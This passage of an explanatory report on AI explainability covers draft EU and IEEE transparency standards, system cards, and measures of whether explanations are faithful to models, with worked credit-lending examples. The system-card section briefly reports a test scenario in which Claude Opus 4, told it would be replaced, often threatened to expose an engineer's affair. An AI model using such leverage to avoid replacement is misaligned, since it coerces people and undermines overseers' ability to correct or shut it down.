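Accuracy and meaning can conflict, because an explanation short enough for most people has to leave things out. Phillips and colleagues therefore let the required accuracy vary with the audience, much as a neuroscientist describes a finding differently to a colleague and to a parent. This is sensible, but it makes the accuracy principle harder to enforce. A lender could defend almost any omission as a simplification, and the report doesn't define when a simplification becomes false. It offers the principles as a structure for future measurement, and researchers were still developing measures of explanation accuracy when it was published.

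### Standards still in draft

The European Union's AI Act gives some standards more legal weight. A high-risk system that conforms to a *harmonised standard* listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding requirements. The European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to develop such standards in May 2023. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the two bodies missed an April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. The delay was one reason the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems.

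CEN and CENELEC announced in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. The two bodies published one, on quality management, in October 2026. The rest were still in development that month, including EN 18229, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight.

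EN 18229 has changed shape several times. Its Part 1 originally covered all three subjects, and they now have a part each:

| Part | Subject | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, open for comment from May |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | Still a draft in early November |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | Draft, with German public comments closing on 7 October |

Part numbers in older documents can differ from the current ones. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a project page from the German standards body DIN, uses "Part 2" for accuracy and robustness. Part 3 was still called "Transparency and human oversight" in March 2026.

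The draft on logging is the easiest to compare with IEEE 7001. According to its table of contents, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) has requirements for choosing which events to log and for storing and protecting the records. The events include those that help people analyse hazardous situations or suggest that someone has substantially modified the system. VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from a German engineering association, describes the transparency part as a set of terms, requirements and guidelines that apply throughout a system's life. It focuses on the instructions that a provider must give to the organisation using the system, such as a bank, whose applicants are a separate audience.

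After each standard is published, the Commission will still review it and decide whether to list it in the Official Journal. The drafting has also drawn criticism for a lack of openness. On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

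In the United States, NIST started a "zero drafts" pilot in 2025, in which its staff prepare preliminary texts for standards bodies to develop further. One topic is how to document AI models and datasets.

All of these documents are voluntary. No one has to adopt IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC 12792 unless a contract or regulator requires it, and NIST's four principles are only proposals in a research report. Even a harmonised standard is optional, although a company that doesn't follow it must show another way that it meets the law. IEEE 7001 is free, while the 45-page ISO/IEC 12792 costs 181 Swiss francs. DIN, the German standards body, charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). A rejected loan applicant who wanted to know what a lender's claim of conformity meant might have to pay to read the standard.

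### System cards

Developers of the largest language models publish a *system card* with a new model, a report that describes how they tested the model, what risks they found and what safeguards they added. Companies began publishing these cards voluntarily, though some laws now require parts of their content.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 runs to more than a hundred pages, most of them about tests of the models' behaviour. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned from company emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It often threatened to reveal the affair. The headings of ISO/IEC 12792 do not specifically call for such a finding, though it is far more informative than a general statement of limitations.

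The same card gives much less detail on other items in the taxonomy. It describes the training data in broad categories, such as public web pages and material from paid contractors, and does not give the size or architecture of either model. OpenAI was more explicit in its March 2023 report on GPT-4, where it cited competition and safety as reasons for withholding such details. An outsider also cannot repeat most of the tests from a card alone, whereas IEEE's higher levels for certifiers can require the materials needed to repeat them.

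Under Phillips and colleagues' definitions, even a system card counts as an explanation, because explanations can include evidence about a system's "process", which covers documentation about the system and its data. A company could therefore satisfy NIST's first principle by publishing a card, although the card would not tell users why the model gave a particular answer.

### What a high level certifies

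Grading a system by the functions it supplies does not test whether its explanations are accurate. In 2021 the "why" and "what if" functions, levels 3 and 4 for users, were beyond the state of the art in robotics. Today any chatbot will answer both kinds of question fluently. If nextVac connected one to its vacuum cleaner, an assessor who checked only that the functions were present could award level 4, even if the chatbot had no access to the software that steers the robot and its answers were guesses.

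Winfield and colleagues mention that SHRDLU, a program that moved blocks around a simulated table, could already answer such questions in 1972. It answered from a record of the goals it had been pursuing. The functions look the same to a user, but only SHRDLU's answers came from the process that produced the action.

IEEE 7001's definition of transparency requires information to be "honest", and Winfield and colleagues explain that false or deceptive information cannot comply. Defenders of the standard can therefore argue that it excludes guesses and does not permit false explanations. However, the definition does not help an assessor detect a false explanation, because the standard describes what kind of transparency each measure should provide and leaves the methods to others. The working group had discussed the danger that a system's own account of events would introduce bias or error.

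The levels for investigators offer better protection, because raw records let someone check a stated reason. If a robot reports that it stopped for a child, the sensor log may show whether anything was in front of it. A lender could make similar checks possible by storing each applicant's file, the version of the model and the reference profile. An auditor could then recalculate the Shapley shares years later and compare them with the letter. If the lender had stored only the letter, the auditor would have nothing to compare it with. For a trained model, a complete log of inputs is therefore more useful than a log of reasons, even though IEEE's scale puts reasons at a higher level.

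It is harder to certify that information is useful than that it is true. RoboTED earns level 1 for users partly because its manual warns parents that a child may become addicted to the toy or trust it too much. It keeps that level even if no parent reads the warning or acts on it. Winfield and colleagues concede that the group sometimes struggled to foresee what people would want transparency for, and that without a purpose in mind it was hard to decide what to require or how to measure it.

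An experiment that compares more and less transparent versions of a system can show whether the extra information changes how people respond, which an assessor with a checklist cannot determine. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a study that used IEEE 7001 to design a more transparent version of a robot's interaction with people. The researchers increased the amount and quality of the information and added gestures and signs.

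Winfield and colleagues also argue that an honest assessment is valuable even when a system scores badly, because it shows what is missing. This is a fair defence of grading, provided that people read the result as an inventory of what the company supplied. Winfield and colleagues hope that more precise standards will follow for particular fields, such as health care, but IEEE lists no active projects for the group that wrote the original standard. A version for lending could require the lender to sample past denials and show that the reasons in its letters match what the model calculated.

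## Measuring whether an explanation matches the model

A rule that the reasons in a lender's letters must match its model's calculations is useful only if an auditor can measure the match. Researchers call this match *faithfulness*. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents how the model reached its output. It contrasts faithfulness with *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

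An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and vice versa. A letter that gives low income as the reason for a decision is plausible but unfaithful if income is not among the model's features. If a model gives lower scores to everyone who applied on a Tuesday because of a chance pattern in its training data, a faithful explanation would mention Tuesdays, but most applicants would think it was a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes that the accompanying explanation reflects the model's reasoning.

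Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge its explanations wouldn't need them. They also reject testing whether users perform better with explanations than without them. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting random meaningful words in a text when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and their results would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

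*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) shows how far the two properties can diverge in practice. The paper brings together seven collections of texts in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. It uses several methods to rank the words in each text by their importance to a model. One method uses the model's *attention weights*, which are numbers the model uses internally to combine words. Another, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results.

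On film reviews, attention matched the human markings better than LIME did, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 (a perfect match would score 1). But when DeYoung and colleagues deleted the top-ranked words, the model's confidence fell by an average of 0.187 for LIME's words and 0.129 for attention's. Attention matched the human markings better on five of the seven collections, but LIME did better on the deletion test on all seven. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also works by altering the text and watching the output.

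### Three formulas

DeYoung and colleagues propose two measures for explanations that name a set of important features. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output being explained, and let R be the set of named features.

Comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depended on the features the explanation names. If it did, removing them should lower the model's score a lot, so a high value is good. Sufficiency tests whether those features are enough to produce the output. It measures how much the score drops when only they remain, so a low value is good, despite the name.

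For explanations that give each feature a number, Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, propose a measure called *infidelity*:

Infidelity = E[ ( I · φ − [s(x) − s(x − I)] )² ]

φ is the list of attributions, and I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a range the tester has chosen. The product I · φ is the change in score that the attributions predict, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. The formula squares the difference between the two and averages the result (E) over many such changes. An infidelity of zero means that the attributions predicted every change in the test exactly.

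### Two notices for one applicant

The declined loan shows how these measures can conflict. The applicant's log-odds differ from the reference profile's by 9.5. Delinquency adds 3 of this, recent inquiries add 2.5, and the combination of short history and high utilisation adds 4, but only when both are present.

Suppose the lender has drafted two notices. Both name the delinquency, but one adds the inquiries and the other adds the short credit history. Shanklin and colleagues give the effects of the four factors but don't score these notices, so the figures in the table below come from simple arithmetic on their example. Removing a factor means giving it the reference profile's value. The risks use the 1.6% reference and the 25% cut-off from the Wells Fargo illustration.

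| Notice names | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Risk without the named factors | Risk with only the named factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 4 | 47.1%, denied | 79.9%, denied |
| Credit history and delinquency | 7 | 6.5 | 16.6%, approved | 24.7%, approved |

The history notice does best on comprehensiveness because correcting the history removes the whole joint effect of 4 and correcting the delinquency removes another 3. The inquiries notice does best on sufficiency. If its two factors are the only adverse ones, the score is lower by just the joint effect of 4, whereas a short history without high utilisation adds nothing.

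DeYoung and colleagues calculate both measures from probabilities, but the order would be the same here, because a higher log-odds always means a higher probability. Based on the risks, an applicant who fixed both problems in the inquiries notice would still be denied, although those two problems alone would have led to a denial. The two problems in the history notice would not have led to a denial on their own, but fixing both would get the applicant approved.

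The conflict arises entirely from the interaction between history and utilisation. If the four effects added up, the fall from removing the named factors and the fall from removing the rest would always total 9.5, so a notice that gained on one measure would gain equally on the other. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests that delete features tacitly assume that different parts of the input contribute independently. This assumption holds for a plain points system, so the two measures always agree for such a system. Neural networks are useful partly because they can learn interactions, so the measures are most likely to conflict for the models that most need explaining.

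Infidelity alone does not establish which explanation best matches the model, because the result depends on which changes the tester chooses. The applicant's Shapley shares are 2 for history, 2 for utilisation, 3 for delinquency and 2.5 for inquiries. If the tester corrects one factor at a time, the shares predict a fall of 2 for history and for utilisation, but the actual fall is 4 for each. The squared errors are 4, 4, 0 and 0, which gives an infidelity of 2. A different list of shares, 4, 4, 3 and 2.5, would have an infidelity of 0. But if the tester corrects all four factors at once, the second list predicts a fall of 13.5 when the actual fall is 9.5. Its infidelity is then 16, while that of the Shapley shares is 0.

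Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known explanation methods each have the lowest possible infidelity for some choice of changes to the input. For tiny changes to single features, the best explanation is the gradient, which gives the slope of the score with respect to each feature. For the complete removal of single features, it is the drop in score from each removal. For the removal of random groups of features with suitable weights, it is the Shapley value. Whoever chooses the changes can therefore determine which method has the lowest infidelity.

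Shanklin and colleagues prove that a different explanation of the same output can score best on each of the three measures. They construct a model with four yes-or-no features and compare three attribution lists. To calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency, they use the two highest-ranked features in each list.

| Attribution list | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
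|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The model in this example is not especially strange. Switching on a feature never lowers its score.

### Inputs unlike the training data

All three measures run the model on altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. For example, a credit file might record both a delinquency and the number of late payments. If an auditor deletes the delinquency but leaves three late payments, the result could be a file that no real customer has. The model will still score it, but the score may reflect how the model handles unrealistic files much more than how much the delinquency mattered.

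Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this problem for images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They took a network that classified photographs with 76.68% accuracy and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each photograph with a uniform colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the altered photographs rather than from the loss of useful information.

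ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is a procedure for testing explanation methods. The tester uses the method to rank the pixels of every image, replaces the top-ranked ones in both the training and the test images, and trains a new network from scratch. If the method found the informative pixels, the new network should do badly.

A small simulation shows what retraining adds. Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of them informative, and ranked the features in exactly the wrong order. When they removed features in that order without retraining the model, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it did not fall until the 12 useless features were gone.

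ROAR takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on three collections of images, which required 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks for each ranking at each level of removal. Several basic methods were no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of an explanation, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better.

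The procedure also has a conceptual problem, because the tester scores a retrained network instead of the one that needed explaining. Suppose a lender's model relies on the delinquency, but the late payments carry the same information. If the tester removes the delinquency and retrains, the new model will use the late payments instead and lose no accuracy. The delinquency would appear unimportant, although the lender's model used it. Hooker and colleagues reply that accuracy would fall sharply once the tester had removed every redundant feature, which is why they test at several levels of removal. That helps someone compare explanation methods, but it doesn't help an auditor with a single letter, because retraining on a whole dataset produces a score only for the method.

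*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) makes the more damaging criticism that an explanation can score well on ROAR without containing any information about the model. Suppose images have two pixels, the correct label always equals the left pixel, and a poor model relies on the right one. A truthful explanation points to the right pixel. After that pixel is removed, a retrained model can still predict every label from the left pixel, so the truthful explanation scores badly. An explanation that always points to the left pixel, whatever the model, gets a perfect score because ROAR rewards finding what is informative in the data.

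Something similar happens with real photographs. When Song and colleagues removed scattered random pixels covering half of each bird photograph, retrained networks were still 71% accurate. When they removed one random rectangle of the same area, accuracy was only 28%. Neither procedure used information about the model, but large gaps destroy more of a picture than scattered dots do. So they blurred the output of various explanation methods, which makes the removed areas more compact. Blurring cannot add information about the model, because it uses only the explanation itself, but it improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons.

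The tester can also avoid strange inputs without retraining by averaging the model's output over realistic cases that share the remaining features, instead of replacing the removed feature with a reference value. But this replaces one assumption with another. Sarpong and Commey note that the averages are hard to estimate, and that the two approaches agree in general only when the features are independent of one another. Features in a credit file are rarely independent.

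### Randomising the model

Some tests alter the model instead of the input. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues studied saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that mattered to an image model. They reasoned that a model's weights contain everything it has learned, so scrambling the weights should change any map that explains the model. For a model with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so any change to the weights changes the explanation.

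Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, and compared the attribution maps before and after. They also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could learn no real connection between picture and label, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), they found that some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, produced maps that did not depend on the model's weights or its training data. Such maps often look convincing because they trace the outlines of objects, which an ordinary edge detector can do without any model.

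Later work made this result less clear-cut. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the images in the test. Its experiments used images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. A good map should highlight only that object, and the maps of a random network should not. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) raises the concern that random weights may make a network's output less smooth and its gradients noisier. A map could then change because of the noise, so the change would not show that the map was faithful to the trained model.

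These tests can only rule methods out, because a method that produced a different meaningless pattern for each set of weights would pass. A lender could run a comparable check by scrambling its credit model and seeing whether the letters change. If they stayed the same, the lender would know that something was badly wrong, but a change wouldn't show that the original letters were right.

### Testing the measures themselves

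Because there were so many measures, researchers began to test them too. Tomsett and colleagues (2020) used methods from psychometrics, the study of how well tests measure mental traits. If two intelligence tests measure the same ability, people who do well on one should tend to do well on the other. According to Shanklin and colleagues, Tomsett's team found that measures of saliency maps do not all capture the same notion of faithfulness.

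Shanklin and colleagues describe several later studies. Chan and colleagues (2022) compared measures by how often they rank a faithful explanation above a random one. This is a sensible minimum, but the researcher must already know which explanation is faithful. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues (2025) concluded that some measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Azzolin and colleagues (2025) questioned whether faithfulness is a sensible design goal at all for graph neural networks, which process networks of connected items such as the atoms in a molecule.

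The strange inputs and the preference for blurred maps are defects because they make a measure respond to something other than the model's use of its features. A better procedure could in principle remove them. In the conflict between the two notices, however, nothing distorted the scores, so a more careful calculation would give the same numbers.

### Stability, brevity and coverage

Faithfulness is only one of the qualities that people want from an explanation. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications that had introduced automatic measures of explanation quality or variants of them. They sorted the measures into 41 groups and matched the groups to seven desirable qualities:

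| Quality | What it requires | Example in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | The explanation reflects the model's true reasoning | The factors in the letter drove the score |
| Plausibility | The explanation fits human expectations | A loan officer finds the reasons sensible |
| Parsimony | The explanation is short | The letter names two factors, not forty |
| Coverage | Every output has an explanation | No declined applicant goes without reasons |
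| Continuity | Similar cases have similar explanations | A few dollars more debt does not change the main reason |
| Consistency | Repeating the calculation gives the same explanation | The lender can reproduce the letter a year later |
| Efficiency | The method is quick and works with many models | The lender can explain each denial on the same day |

Dembinsky and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean faithfulness, and their "continuity" and "consistency" are two kinds of stability. Fidelity has attracted by far the most attention. Eighteen of the 41 groups measure it directly and three more do so in part, compared with two groups for coverage and one for efficiency. Dembinsky and colleagues say this is partly because the other qualities are easy to measure. For example, a lender can count the denials that lack an explanation, or time the calculation.

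Most of these qualities are worth little without fidelity. If a lender sent every declined applicant the sentence "Your credit history was too weak", the letters would be short and the lender could produce them instantly. They would also cover every denial and never vary between similar applicants. Yeh and colleagues make the same point mathematically. They define *max-sensitivity* as the largest change in an explanation when the input moves by no more than a small distance r:

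Max-sensitivity = max ‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖, over all inputs y within r of x.

Sensitivity measures how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. An explanation that never changes gets the best possible score, even if it doesn't match the model. "On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations" therefore combines sensitivity with infidelity, which measures the error when an explanation is used to predict how the model's output changes with its input. The paper shows that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both scores if the averaging is moderate.

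Too much stability can make an explanation unfaithful. Suppose a lender's model treats a credit history as short if it is under 24 months. The model will treat two applicants with nearly identical files differently if one has 23 months of history and the other has 24, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that difference. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg describe the stability test as applying when both the inputs and the outputs are similar.

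Parsimony can conflict with fidelity, but Jacovi and Goldberg argue that even long explanations are approximations that lose some information about the model. They expect that nobody will ever find a perfectly faithful explanation, so they want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and kinds of input, rather than whether it is faithful.

A scale of this kind needs a threshold above which an explanation is good enough, but Dembinsky and colleagues found that few measures have one. Without it, an auditor can conclude very little from a comprehensiveness score of 5.5. For credit decisions, the lender's cut-off can serve as the threshold, and the auditor can check whether removing the factors named in the explanation would have changed the decision.

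The most widely used group of measures, with 119 references, compares explanations with a supposedly correct answer, often based on what people marked as relevant. Dembinsky and colleagues warn that this comparison tends to measure plausibility, since a model may have reached its output for reasons no person would give. An accurate explanation of a badly designed model would then get a low score.

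### Whether one measure is correct

Shanklin and colleagues think it is a mistake to respond to this disagreement by continuing to look for the right measure. They argue that "faithfulness" names a relation between an explanation and a model but leaves part of that relation unspecified, and that only the explanation's intended use can specify it.

Their argument starts from a common description of the existing measures. Each measure specifies some altered inputs to compare with the original (ν), a rule for what counts in the explanation's favour (ℓ), and a way of combining the results (𝒜):

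Faithfulness = 𝒜[ ℓ(ω) ], with comparisons ω drawn from ν.

Comprehensiveness uses one altered input, with the named features removed, and a large fall in the model's score counts in the explanation's favour. Sufficiency removes all the other features instead, and a small fall is good. Faithfulness correlation removes many random groups of features and calculates how closely the fall in the score for each group correlates with the sum of the group's attributions. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published measures in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations.

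Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible sources of the disagreement. People may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share one idea but make it precise in different ways, or they may agree on the exact quantity but make different errors in measuring it. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the eight measures differ in how they make a shared idea precise. An explanation can be accurate only if it makes a definite claim, and a list of factors can be read as making more than one. "Delinquency and inquiries" might mean "without these, we would have approved you" or "these alone were enough for us to deny you". In the loan example, the first claim is false and the second is true. For "credit history and delinquency", the first is true and the second is false.

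The loan example is also strong evidence that the disagreement isn't measurement error. Everything about that model is known, yet the two measures still rank the two notices in opposite orders. No further fact about the model could show which notice is more faithful. Averaging the measures wouldn't help either, because the applicant couldn't use the average to answer either of the questions they might have.

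The case against rival ideas of faithfulness is weaker. One such idea is that an explanation should trace the steps inside the model, regardless of how removing a feature changes the output. Shanklin and colleagues mention this possibility, but their framework includes only measures that use the model's scores. ROAR retrains the model, so it falls outside the framework. Because the framework excludes measures with a different standard of accuracy, it is unsurprising that the measures inside it share one. Shanklin and colleagues limit their conclusion to feature attributions and lists of important features.

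Even a perfect trace of the model's internal steps would not establish one correct measure for short explanations. The Wells Fargo network uses all ten features in every prediction, so a complete trace would contain all ten, and someone would still have to choose which two to put in the letter.

A complete explanation of the loan score would list every effect, including the interaction. It would correctly predict the score for all 16 combinations of the four factors, so it would pass any test that uses those combinations. A defender of a single measure might therefore argue that only a complete explanation is truly faithful. This seems right, but applicants receive short letters, which must leave something out. Which omissions are acceptable depends on what the applicant will do with the letter. Sarpong and Commey reach a similar view of attribution methods. They consider the question of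 which attribution is correct usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which mathematical properties a person prefers.

Some explanations are still worse than others on both measures. A notice that lists credit history and inquiries has a comprehensiveness of 6.5 and a sufficiency of 7, both worse than for one that lists history and delinquency. A notice that lists history and utilisation has a comprehensiveness of 4 and a sufficiency of 5.5, both worse than for one that lists delinquency and inquiries. A notice that gives low income as the reason has the worst possible result, because removing a feature the model doesn't use changes nothing and keeping only that feature loses the full 9.5. An auditor can reject all three notices without first deciding what faithfulness requires.

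The freedom to choose a measure can be abused. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the Wells Fargo procedure, which names the factors with the largest Shapley shares, always gets the best possible score on one version of faithfulness correlation. A lender using it could therefore truthfully report that every notice it sent was as faithful as possible on a published type of measure. This would not show whether the notices help anyone, because the method and the measure make the same assumptions. Dembinsky and colleagues describe a similar risk for counterfactuals, which developers often generate by optimising the same qualities they later measure.

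Deciding what an explanation will be used for settles some of the open choices. A credit notice, for example, explains why the lender denied an application instead of approving it. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the reference profile should be close to the approval threshold, so that the explanation compares the applicant with what they needed for approval. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, although its published example uses a much stronger applicant as the reference.

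A notice's purpose does not fully determine which factors it should name. If the notice is meant to help people find errors in their files, there is a good case for naming history or utilisation, since correcting either one lowers the log-odds by 4, more than correcting the delinquency or the inquiries. But choosing factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work for every model. Suppose a different model adds a penalty if an applicant has either a short history or high utilisation. For an applicant with both, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so a notice that followed this rule would mention neither. Shanklin and colleagues leave open how to treat such interactions.

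The simplest remedy may be for the letter to state exactly what it claims, such as "We would have approved you without the short credit history and the delinquency" or "The delinquency and the recent inquiries were enough for a denial on their own." A lender can check either claim by running the model once. An auditor who receives the claim, the applicant's file, the reference profile and the cut-off can also check it, without choosing a measure of faithfulness.

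## What can be concluded from an explanation that matches the model

An auditor who has confirmed the claims in a lender's letter knows how the model treats one applicant's file. People often also want to draw conclusions about borrowers or patients in general. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that popular explanation methods don't support such conclusions, because they regularly give importance to features unrelated to the *target*, the outcome the model predicts. For a credit model, the target is whether the customer defaults.

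### Suppressor variables

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at every age. Blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people, so a reading of 140 might be normal for a 70-year-old but 20 points too high for a 30-year-old. A model given only the reading cannot distinguish these two patients, but if it is also given their ages, it can subtract the normal level for each age and predict the disease from what remains.

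Age therefore improves the predictions, although age alone does not help predict who has the disease. Haufe and colleagues, who use this example, call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. It has no statistical association with the target, but the model uses it to remove irrelevant variation from a related feature that is associated with the target.

An accurate explanation of this model would list age as important and give it a negative sign, because the same reading is more worrying in a younger patient. A doctor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the disease mostly affects the young.

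Haufe and colleagues also give two small mathematical examples. In the simpler one, the target is Y and the features are X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y and

X₁ = Y − X₂.

The best model adds the features, each with a weight of 1, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. If Y is 5 and X₂ is 3, X₁ is 2. If X₂ is 1 instead, X₁ is 4 and the sum is still 5. The output is statistically independent of X₂, yet X₂ has the same weight as X₁. Haufe and colleagues think such cases cast doubt on the idea that a model "bases its decision" on a feature.

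The other example adds noise that no model can remove completely:

X₁ = Y + H₁ and X₂ = H₂.

Here Y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. H₁ and H₂ are random noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₂ consists of noise alone, but if c is not zero, it helps to estimate the noise in X₁. The best estimate of H₁ from X₂ is (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂, and the best model subtracts it:

f = X₁ − (c·s₁/s₂)·X₂.

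The ratio of the two weights is therefore −c·s₁/s₂. If the noise variances are 0.8 and 0.5 and the correlation is 0.8, the ratio is −0.8 × √(0.8/0.5), or about −1.01. The uninformative feature, X₂, gets about as much weight as the informative one, even though predictions from X₂ alone would be no better than chance. The subtraction cuts the noise variance from 0.8 to 0.288, which raises the accuracy of the predictions from 86.8% to 96.9%.

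Although X₁ and X₂ have equal weights in this example, X₂ varies less, so its typical Shapley share is only about half as large. But ignoring the smaller shares would not solve the problem in general, because a suppressor can have more than twice the weight of the informative feature (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*).

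### Which methods are affected

Haufe and colleagues propose a minimum requirement for explanation methods, the *statistical association property*. A method has this property if it gives importance to a feature only when that feature is statistically associated with the target. In symbols, where eⱼ is the importance of feature j:

eⱼ ≠ 0 ⇒ Xⱼ and Y are not independent.

Wilming and colleagues worked out what a range of methods produce for the example with correlated noise. Most of them give X₂ some importance:

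| Method | How it works | Importance for the suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Takes the slope of the score for each feature | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Adds up the slopes on a path from a reference to the input | Yes |
| LIME | Fits a simple model to altered copies of the input | Yes |
| SHAP | Estimates Shapley values for a prediction | Yes |
| Counterfactual explanation | Finds the smallest change that flips the decision | Yes |
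| Permutation importance | Shuffles a feature's values among cases and measures the loss of accuracy | Yes |
| Partial dependence plot | Varies one feature and averages the output over the others | Yes |
| Pattern | Takes the covariance of each feature with the model's output | No |
| M-plot | Averages the output over cases that share a feature's value | No |
| FIRM | Measures how much that average varies | No |

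The table leaves out layer-wise relevance propagation, a neural-network method that Haufe and colleagues also list as affected. All the methods that pass use the correlations in the training data, but using them is not enough to pass. One version of SHAP averages over realistic cases instead of treating the features as independent, and it still attributes part of the prediction to the suppressor.

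For an input with X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 0, the counterfactual method finds the nearest point at which the decision flips, roughly X₁ = 0.51 and X₂ = 0.50. This counterfactual changes the uninformative feature about as much as the informative one.

Tests of faithfulness do not catch the problem, because they correctly show that the model depends on X₂. Removing X₂ makes the predictions worse, so a test based on removal would count its importance as correct. Retraining the model without X₂ would not reveal the problem either, because the new model would reach only 86.8%.

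A simple model does not avoid the difficulty. The best model in each example is linear with two features, and anyone can read its weights. Haufe and colleagues conclude that people cannot interpret even "interpretable" models unambiguously without knowing how the training data arose. They include models that use very few features and *generalised additive models*, which add up a separate curve for each feature, though they accept that a short list of features leaves less to investigate. Their criticism applies to conclusions about patients or borrowers, but a reader of a two-feature formula can still see exactly what it calculates.

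### Debugging, discrimination, discovery and advice

People who debug a model often compare its explanation with expert knowledge. The paper that introduced LIME describes a doctor who sees that "sneeze" and "headache" counted towards a prediction of flu and uses this to decide whether to trust the prediction. If a model uses age as a suppressor, this check can mislead the doctor, who may reject a sound model because it uses age or accept age as a risk factor because the model is accurate.

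The explanation also does not distinguish a suppressor from a *confounder*, a variable that affects both the features and the target. If a model relies on a confounder and a hospital later uses the model where that confounder is absent, the model will be less accurate. A developer needs to know whether a suspicious feature is a suppressor or a confounder before removing it.

Evidence of discrimination is ambiguous for a similar reason. A hiring model that gives weight to an applicant's sex may be lowering women's scores, or it may be correcting for another feature. If women in the data have fewer years of continuous employment because of parental leave, but do the job equally well, an accurate model would raise their scores to compensate. Sex would appear in the explanation in both cases. Comparing the scores of men and women who later performed equally well would help distinguish the two.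 Whether an employer may legally use sex for such a correction is a separate question.

Scientists may want to use explanations to find new causes of disease. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts epilepsy from seizure activity in one brain region and uses a signal from an unaffected region to cancel noise. An explanation that highlights both regions could lead researchers to study the unaffected one.

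Advice on what to change depends on whether the person wants a different prediction or a different outcome. A genetic condition may cause a symptom that a model uses for diagnosis. Treating the symptom would change the prediction but not the condition. Haufe and colleagues therefore consider it irresponsible to use counterfactuals as advice on how to change the real outcome. This may not matter to a declined loan applicant, who wants the lender's decision to change. But a debt counsellor who wants to prevent a default needs to know what causes defaults, which the model's counterfactuals do not show.

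Even advice about the prediction can fail, because changing one feature may change another. In the example where X₁ = Y − X₂, editing X₂ in the file changes the output, but changing X₂ in reality also changes X₁ and leaves the output the same. Credit files contain similar links. An applicant could lower their utilisation by opening another card, since the same debt would be a smaller share of their total credit limit, but applying for the card would add an inquiry. If the applicant had followed the advice to lower their utilisation and have no recent inquiries, and the model counted the new inquiry like the old ones, the risk would go back up from 24.7% to 79.9%.

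### Limits on questions about the model

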